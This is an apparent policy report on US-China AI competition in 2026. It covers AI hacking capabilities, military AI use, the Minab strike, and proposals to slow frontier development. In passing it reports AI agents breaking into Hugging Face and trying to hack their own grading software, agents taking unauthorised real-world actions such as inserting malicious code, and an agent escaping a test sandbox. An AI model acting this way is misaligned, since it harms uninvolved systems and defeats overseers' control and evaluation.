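Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3, which it had specifically trained to find security flaws. In August it delayed the release of the weights by two weeks while selected security companies tested the model. By Z.ai's own measurements, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Epoch AI's estimate of the lag, which combines several tests, is a better guide to the model's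 general hacking ability. The delay gave defenders two weeks, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws, and those limits have no end date, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains.

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability itself by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Giving up some performance for safety is unusual for a company trying to win users. But the model's predecessor had scored 33 percent, so most of the increase remained, probably because a model that is good at writing and testing software has already learned much of what hacking requires. Someone who downloads K3.1 Pro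 could also train it on the missing material.

Open weights also help defenders. When OpenAI's models accidentally broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic quoted in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both have a point, since companies that employ security engineers can benefit from GLM-5.2 at once but are a small share of the companies attackers can reach.

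Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese hospitals and power companies are also excluded from its early-access programmes. A strong Chinese open-weight model may be their best available defence. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), China's top intelligence official has warned about American AI models.

### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

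The predicted wave of attacks was slow to appear. Martin reported that in September software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable increase in attacks. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, still expected attacks to grow because attackers can use AI more freely than defenders.

On 24 November the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Most leading open-weight models are Chinese. The resellers give attackers access to closed models, most of which are American, much as they do for distillers.

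The NCSC did not publish the number of attacks. In its annual report three weeks earlier, the agency had observed that exploitation of flaws had not risen in line with the number discovered. The two findings are compatible if attackers were using AI for attacks they would have attempted anyway. The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. So far, AI-assisted attacks have mainly harmed organisations that neglected basic precautions, and a longer American lead would not have helped them much, because fixes for many such weaknesses already exist.

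### Zero Energy

Until late 2026, evaluators had mostly tested models on networks where the designers had planted an attack route. UK AISI then built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security and no planted route. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the network's design had gone through a security review. On 1 December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the best models of the summer, had never succeeded.

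*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. However, UK AISI had switched off the safeguards, there were no active defenders, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. The models still found ways in that the designers had not planned, which answers one of the main objections to The Last Ones.

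UK AISI has not yet published a result for a Chinese model on Zero Energy, so the lag on this test is unknown. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind at hacking, one could match Astra around March or April 2027, but the lag could also be as short as the three months between the first American and Chinese successes on The Last Ones. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said before Astra's release that the model had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and it initially gave only trusted testers access to the strongest hacking abilities. The NCSC responded to the December result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which advises all organisations to reconsider their risks.

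The most capable models also cause incidents that nobody intended. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the intrusion at Hugging Face. During the summer, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests, mostly by simple means. In UK AISI's tests in late July, agents acted against real people or organisations in ten of 122 runs. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions* attributes 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. All of these models were American, which means that a longer American lead can bring dangers of its own. This does not show that Chinese models are safer, since Chinese labs disclose little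 about their internal tests.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Encryption protects bank payments, private messages and software updates. Much of it depends on mathematical problems that are easy to create but extremely hard to solve without a secret key. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and found a better attack on a deliberately simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected a system in use.

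On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. The companies say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the American post-quantum standards, newer methods that rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Faisal (2026) notes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that RSA-2048, a standard that much of online finance relies on, remains unbroken. Johnson (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that no general collapse of encryption is imminent.

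The defender's window is especially demanding here because one company's update cannot repair a flaw in the mathematics, as it could a software bug. Everyone who uses the method has to change to another one, including the makers of devices that rarely receive updates. The NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their switch to post-quantum methods. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Amazon, Apple, Google and five other companies supported the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Even a fast switch cannot protect old messages, because a foreign intelligence service can record encrypted traffic now and read it once it finds the weakness.

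The findings also started an argument over whether the United States could keep such knowledge to itself. Faisal summarises a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both labs to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency disputes that account and denies slowing AI. With a pause, fewer people would know the methods, fewer copies could leak, and defenders would have longer to switch. But the NSA also collects foreign intelligence, so it has a second reason to want such weaknesses kept secret.

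Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs, and that a pause would not prevent adversaries from making them too. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI, which a pause would restrict, cite her argument and add that "American labs are not the only research labs".

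The time it takes outsiders to repeat a secret discovery in cryptography has varied. A mathematician at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented the equivalent of RSA in 1973 and kept it secret, and three researchers at MIT invented it again four years later. But IBM knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers by 1974 and kept it quiet after discussions with the NSA, and academics did not publish it for more than a decade. AI probably makes such long secrecy less likely, because a lab can now search for weaknesses without first finding a genius. Two American companies made discoveries of this kind within months of each other, although they have not said whether they found the same weaknesses.

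If Chinese labs are six to nine months behind, they could have models of similar ability around mid-2027, or later if the unreleased American models are far ahead of the public ones. They may also search more purposefully now that they know there is something to find. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have switched by then, but many banks, hospitals and government offices will probably need longer.

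## 2024 to 2026: military use and the value of a lead

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), want AI for much more than hacking. Chinese doctrine divides military modernisation into mechanisation (better machines and weapons), informatisation (connecting them through networks) and "intelligentization", in which AI analyses the resulting data so commanders can decide faster and strike more precisely. In a war, the PLA would try to paralyse its opponent by attacking the sensors, communication links and command posts its forces rely on to work together, and it expects AI to help find the weakest of these.

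### What the PLA has tried to buy

Most of the public evidence comes from procurement notices. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One unit wanted a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted software to predict social unrest from news and social media, identify submarines in sonar recordings, or combine satellite, radar and video data about the same target. Another unit requested a library for making fake videos, built from material in at least ten languages. Many requests were for decision support systems, which sort information and suggest courses of action. The PLA values these systems partly because it has doubts about its own officers.

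The notices show experiments more than finished weapons. Most had small budgets and schedules of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The collection excludes classified purchases, and a request does not show whether the unit received what it asked for. Outsiders also cannot easily check the quotations, because the notices are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues do not identify them individually.

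Later notices name particular language models. The examples below come from McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* and from IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which summarises the records in the House chairmen's November report.

| Date | Models named | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM | Use on a military office network | IANS |
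| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber range with "intelligent attack" | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | Research on electromagnetic and infrared characteristics | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, flight path analysis, image comparison | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | Qwen, DeepSeek | Servers for a command information system | IANS |
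| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Writing software and building agents on an isolated network | IANS |

The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

The May 2025 notice also included a request for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American chips, although Jensen Huang of Nvidia had said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them. Reuters journalists found that PLA affiliates also wanted and used Huawei's chips (Taipei Times, 2025). McFaul and Bresnick conclude that tighter chip controls would hold back the PLA, both directly and by slowing the civilian labs whose models it uses.

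The direct effect is probably small. Sixteen chips are a tiny fraction of the millions that China has, and no export control is likely to stop an army from getting sixteen. The effect through civilian labs could be larger, but only for tasks that need the newest models, and translating documents and comparing images don't need them. The PLA can also use open-weight models from other countries, and Recorded Future (2025) judges it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry have done so for intelligence work. The "DeepSeek-70B" in the notice was probably a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs.

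### The PLA's suppliers

Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion encourages civilian companies to work for the armed forces, with mixed success so far. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* analyses 2,857 AI contracts that the PLA awarded to 1,560 organisations in 2023 and 2024. Eleven of the fifteen most successful bidders were state-owned companies or defence research institutions. But private companies won most of the contracts for tools based on DeepSeek, according to Cheung and Lau's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025). One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a hardware company that builds its servers mainly around Huawei chips.

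A contract that names DeepSeek does not show that DeepSeek took part, because anyone can download its models. The evidence about Zhipu (Z.ai) is more direct. According to IANS, the House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence bureau had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu, but they did not say what the visitors discussed.

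Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek's models are. Some told colleagues that the models were small enough for drones and suited to electronic warfare. Others, at an artillery academy, warned that R1 was too large for small vehicles and that V3, which they considered more compact, sometimes gave dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. The full versions of R1 and V3 are the same size, so at least part of this debate is based on a mistake. The researchers may have confused the full versions with DeepSeek's smaller models. If so, some of the PLA's experts did not know these systems well in 2025.

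### Drone swarms and the chain of command

At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed underwater drones, unmanned ground vehicles and combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. In March 2026 state television showed Atlas, a system that launches a swarm of drones from a ground vehicle. In the Global Times article *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, Liang (2026) reports that a research institute of the state electronics company CETC sees China moving from small demonstrations to large-scale use. The institute also warned that hundreds of drones flying together can look impressive without being effective in combat. A useful swarm has to survive attack, understand its surroundings and plan for itself.

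It also needs officers who are allowed to act. In November 2026, writers in the PLA's official newspaper argued that drone warfare was too fast for China's chain of command, and pointed to Delta, the Ukrainian battlefield information system. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that American analysts doubt the Communist Party will let lower-ranking officers decide for themselves.

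The PLA's official position is that a human commander must make the final decision. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles in the same newspaper for phrases expressing this idea. The number of articles asserting it rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Much of the increase reflects more writing about AI, since articles on AI rose from 967 to 2,513, but the idea also became somewhat more common relative to the number of AI articles.

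Xi Jinping has removed many of the commanders on whom this position depends. Only one of the six members he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 remains, and that member has never commanded troops in the field. Lim suggests that Xi hopes AI will make up for officers he does not trust. That is plausible, but a newspaper's articles cannot show what Xi thinks. Some Chinese officers want to go further than the official position. According to InternetUA's summary of a Bloomberg report, the head of a PLA engineering university wrote in a military journal that AI should automate decisions in real time.

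### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States has used AI on a much larger scale in war. Its Maven system, built by the software company Palantir, gathers intelligence from many sources on one screen, suggests targets and helps staff plan attacks. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

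That is one target every 86 seconds. Twenty teams working around the clock that day would have had about 29 minutes to check each target. Staff can prepare many targets before a war starts, so the real time may have been longer. Errors in the data also matter more at this scale. If 1 percent of the entries in a list of 1,000 targets are out of date, ten strikes will hit the wrong thing.

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave a death toll of at least 175, while a United Nations mission later counted 157. A Bloomberg investigation, summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), reported that at least 123 of the dead were children. The officials Bloomberg spoke to blamed wrong intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts as well as too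 much reliance on AI, although Erfan's headline mentions only AI.

The most detailed account of the errors comes from American officials, whose statements China's state broadcaster CCTV repeated in September. The United States had identified the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018 commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to warn them about outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

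Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed that a human had made the final decision, which is consistent with Bloomberg's report. On the public evidence, AI apparently passed on an old human error rather than mistaking a school for a base, and people approved the strike without finding the error. Final human approval protects civilians only if the person has the time and information to challenge the system's recommendation.

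The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the exact role of AI remains unresolved. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the Pentagon also delayed an intelligence review. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Using more AI could help because software can compare thousands of sites with recent images faster than people can. It would have helped in Minab only if the software had had access to those images and somebody had acted on its warning.

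### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude during the war. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in Minab, according to The Next Web.

Anthropic was by then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. It had sought assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026),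 by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

The government has reason to worry that a supplier could change or withdraw a system during a war, and Anthropic has reason to worry that the law may permit uses of AI that its makers consider unsafe or wrong. The dispute shows that an American lab's lead does not automatically give the American armed forces a lead. An army can run an open-weight model without anyone's permission, as the PLA can with DeepSeek's.

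### What turns a better model into a stronger army

According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon's annual report on China, released in December 2025, said that the gap between American and Chinese language models had narrowed during 2024. This does not necessarily mean that the gap between the two countries' weapons also narrowed.

Militaries need data that chatbots do not learn from the internet. A model that writes software well was probably trained on few recordings of American submarines, which a navy can collect only by keeping sensors in the sea for years. Militaries also need to connect their systems, as the forgotten note about Minab shows.

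Hardware in the field is another limit. DeepSeek's V3 needs 671 gigabytes of memory when its parameters are stored as 8-bit numbers, many times what a small drone can carry. A drone could send its pictures to a larger computer elsewhere, but an enemy can jam the connection. Small drones therefore depend on much smaller models, often ones that only recognise images. Chinese companies have been good at those for years.

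A faster model also helps less if other steps remain slow. Suppose a headquarters needs 30 minutes to find a target, 20 to plan an attack and 40 to get approval. AI that makes the first two steps ten times faster reduces the total from 90 minutes to 45. After that, even an infinitely fast model could save only five more minutes. Letting a junior officer approve the attack would save up to 40 minutes, but that is a political decision.

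Factories matter at least as much as a lead in AI models. The House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China describe how cheap drones from the Chinese company DJI became standard equipment for American police, farmers and power companies. DJI did this without a frontier language model. McFaul and Bresnick have seen PLA notices requesting DJI's drones. A country that can make such machines by the million can replace those it loses in a war. Luong adds that China's factories and AI developers help each other, because cheap open models spread quickly through factories and robots, where their use produces data from real work.

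These limits affect some military uses more than others. Software is most of what a hacker needs, so a lead of a few months can matter a great deal in cyberattacks. Such a lead can also matter in intelligence analysis if an agency already has the documents and computers. It matters least for drone swarms and submarine detection, where new equipment takes years to build.

CNAS (2026) recommends judging Chinese systems by what they can do, not only by how far behind they are. If the PLA could track every American warship near Taiwan, the American navy would be in danger even if the United States had been able to do the same to Chinese ships a year earlier.

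### Anthropic's case for a long lead

Anthropic argues in its paper *2028*, published in May 2026, that the country with the best AI will have great influence over the military balance and over how far governments can repress their people. It expects transformative AI by 2028, which it compares to a "country of geniuses in a data center". When a model becomes better at choosing targets, coordinating swarms or finding software flaws, Anthropic writes, the government that controls it can deploy the new ability "in weeks, not years". Better AI would also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI would widen the lead in other technologies.

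Dictators need people to watch, report and arrest others. Some of these enforcers may refuse, and all of them cost money. AI could do much of their work. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric records and the monitoring of communications, and warns that frontier models would make such systems cheaper and more pervasive. It also expects China to export them to other autocrats.

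Anthropic then describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped most distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, democracies set the rules for AI, and the American advantage deters aggression. In the second, the United States has done too little. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China more than makes up the difference by adopting them faster in its economy, armed forces and hacking units.

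If a country can win with slightly worse models that it uses better, as in the second scenario, having the best model cannot by itself decide the balance of power. Anthropic openly concedes this and lists domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience alongside model intelligence, although it considers intelligence the most important.

The claim about repression is strongest for future systems. China built its surveillance in Xinjiang with technology far simpler than today's language models, so an American lead would not have prevented it. Cheung and Lau report that Chinese police have tested DeepSeek for analysing video and integrating case files, but that in 2025 they used it mostly to draft documents. A longer American lead might delay a system that could read and understand everyone's messages, but it would do little to stop the Chinese government from using models it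 already has. Other governments can use those models too, because their weights are open.

### Ding's reply

Jeffrey Ding replied about two weeks later in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter. He compares Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma and says that people in AI policy have thought AGI was two years away ever since he entered the field in 2017.

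Ding's main objection comes from his historical research on more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which found that each took a long time to spread through economies and armies. Electricity changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communication, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. On this view, the first country to invent a technology gains less than one that trains enough engineers and reorganises enough workplaces to use it everywhere.

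Ding does not think China has the advantage in adoption either. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, although China has large cloud companies such as Alibaba. He also finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff efficiently between military and civilian industry. This contradicts Anthropic's second scenario, in which China adopts AI faster. If Ding is right, the United States could keep its advantage even with a small lead in models. Chip controls might then do more harm than good, because they encourage China to build its own chip industry during the decades in which AI spreads.

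Ding also rejects Anthropic's claim of "weeks, not years". He notes that Anthropic's evidence was a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. He thinks people have overestimated the role of AI in the drones used there.

In Maven's case, each side seems to be right about a different part of the process. The Pentagon began the project in 2017, almost nine years before the war in Iran, and needed that time to connect data, train staff and persuade commanders. This fits Ding's history. But once an army has such a system, its engineers can replace the language model inside it fairly quickly. Chinese suppliers also work fast, though launching a product is much easier than getting an army to rely on it. China Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* reports that the Xiamen company DataExa launched MilClaw, a military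 version of the AI agent OpenClaw, in March 2026.

Ding's argument is weakest in comparing AI to electricity, because AI may be able to help with its own adoption, for instance by writing the software that connects old databases, whereas electricity could not help engineers install it. Ding acknowledges that self-improving AI could spread faster, but replies that even a team of three engineers at OpenAI, which built a product without writing any code by hand, had to reorganise its work and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up after the AI. An army of millions would need much longer. This reply was fair in May 2026 but has become somewhat weaker since, because AI agents have improved quickly. However, they cannot retrain officers or build factories as fast as they write code.

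### Speed and nuclear weapons

A country that believes its opponent can act in minutes has a reason to let machines decide. If both sides do this, one system can react to the other's mistake before a person has checked it. Probasco and colleagues worry in particular about the PLA's interest in systems that interpret world events from public sources. In a crisis, governments often send signals by moving ships or choosing their words carefully, and they expect experienced people to interpret these signals. An AI system might misunderstand such a signal, or an enemy might feed it false reports.

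Rare events are also hard to predict. Suppose the true chance of a surprise attack on a given day is one in 10,000, and a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks but also gives a false alarm on 1 percent of peaceful days. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is

(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 1 percent

In other words, about 99 of every 100 alarms are false. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. An officer with less time or more trust in the system might have passed the warning on.

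Chinese military writers recognise part of this problem. According to *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026), the PLA's newspaper said in June 2026 that AI models alter facts to suit their users' biases, and called this a "severe threat". A commander who already expects an attack could receive an analysis that confirms that expectation.

AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence even if humans keep control of decisions about nuclear weapons, as Washington and Beijing have said they should. Deterrence depends on each side knowing that enough of the other's weapons would survive a surprise attack to strike back. Countries therefore hide some of their weapons in submarines and on mobile launchers. If AI could find these by combining data from many sensors, their owner might fear losing them and feel pressure to use them early in a crisis. The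 PLA has made many requests for submarine detection, which could help it find nuclear-armed submarines, although the requests mostly seem to concern conventional war around Taiwan. A successful first strike would also require finding all of an enemy's submarines at the same moment, which is much harder than finding one.

### Would rivals sabotage a state that was about to win?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argued that a large lead might itself be dangerous. If one state seemed close to AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, first perhaps by hacking it and in the extreme case by bombing its data centres. They would have the same reason to act if they feared that the state would lose control of its AI. The three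 expect each major power, knowing this, to hold back from an open bid for dominance. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

They want governments to make this deterrence more stable by agreeing on what would provoke sabotage, building data centres away from cities and allowing some inspection. They also oppose a secret American crash programme to build superintelligence, because China would probably notice it and respond.

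The logic depends on a comparison that a rival would have to make. Let p be the probability that the leader will achieve dominance if left alone, q the probability that sabotage prevents this, L the loss to the rival if it happens, and C the expected cost of sabotage, including retaliation and war. In simplified form, sabotage is worthwhile if

p × q × L > C

Critics doubt that governments could estimate these numbers. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states cannot reliably observe each other's progress. A government that watched only large data centres could miss an efficiency breakthrough like DeepSeek's, or mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), also questions whether a state would have time to react and whether its attack would do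 lasting damage. A lab can store copies of its weights in several places and start again, which makes q small.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the research organisation RAND raise a different objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They argue that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so peace continues as long as nobody attacks. MAIM requires a state to attack first, based on a forecast, and the target may have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the alternatives are worse.

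The critics seem right that MAIM would be less stable than nuclear deterrence, but a government might still attempt sabotage because it had overestimated p, even if the attack was unlikely to work. The case for a long American lead could make this more likely. If Anthropic persuades officials in Beijing that a lead of 12 to 24 months would decide the balance of power, they will estimate both p and L to be higher than if they believe Ding. American labs that keep their strongest models secret make it harder for Beijing to correct an overestimate.

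## September to December 2026: would an American slowdown hand the lead to China?

In May 2026 Anthropic wanted the United States to extend its lead over China to 12 to 24 months. On 12 September its chief executive, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), asked American labs to adopt "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had already asked the US government in July to prepare for something similar. Because Amodei leads a major lab, his proposal made urgent the old objection that China would carry on and take the lead.

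### Amodei's proposal

Amodei gave two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. His second reason was the July break-in at Hugging Face, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software that graded their work. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

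The incident at Hugging Face is undisputed, but the evidence for the acceleration is mixed. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, while IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup as of August 2026.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then. He now believes that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk, and that the United States could take that time without giving up its lead.

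His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that the evaluators could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. They would need government support for this, because some cooperation between competitors is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The only firm commitment was that Anthropic would give evaluators this access to its own work, and it did not promise to slow down alone.

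Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. Karpf agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that preserved the companies' current order would benefit the leader. Support from competitors does not remove the suspicion of self-interest, since companies that are behind also gain when the leader slows down.

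### The response in Washington

Donald Trump called the dire warnings about AI exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The day after the essay appeared, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said on television, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). Two days later he added that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

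Johnson was rejecting a moratorium, a complete stop that Amodei had not proposed. Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. The worry still applies to a slowdown, though less strongly. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump against Amodei's version of a slowdown.

Four days before the essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had stated the stakes even more strongly, saying that if China pulled away in AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). His later remarks were less absolute. In mid-September he was open to discussing shared risks with China. In October he criticised "alarmism" but conceded that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable (International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*,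 2026). Johnson also seemed more interested by the end of September, when he called a White House meeting between Trump and industry leaders one of the most historic ever held there (Speaker of the House Mike Johnson's *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*, 2026).

### What the plans would limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He outlines an American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators and taken other voluntary steps towards these principles.

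Amodei wants to negotiate with China about safety while "holding the line on export controls". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his answer to the objection that a slowdown would hand China the lead, which is that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backs three export-control bills: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. Under his plan, the United States would therefore try to slow China's progress as well as its own, whether or not Beijing agrees.

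Evaluators can check a company's promises only if they can report what they find. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's October assessment, although METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. An American regulator might accept this arrangement, but a Chinese lab deciding whether to slow down in return would have little reason to accept it.

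OpenAI wants to limit capability itself. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote on 30 November that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. They proposed that labs agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they did not say what the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. OpenAI says shared rules are needed so that careful labs do not fall behind. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and says the pause had "a real competitive cost". But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls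 it imperative to keep building smarter AI, partly because countries see the most capable systems as vital to their security.

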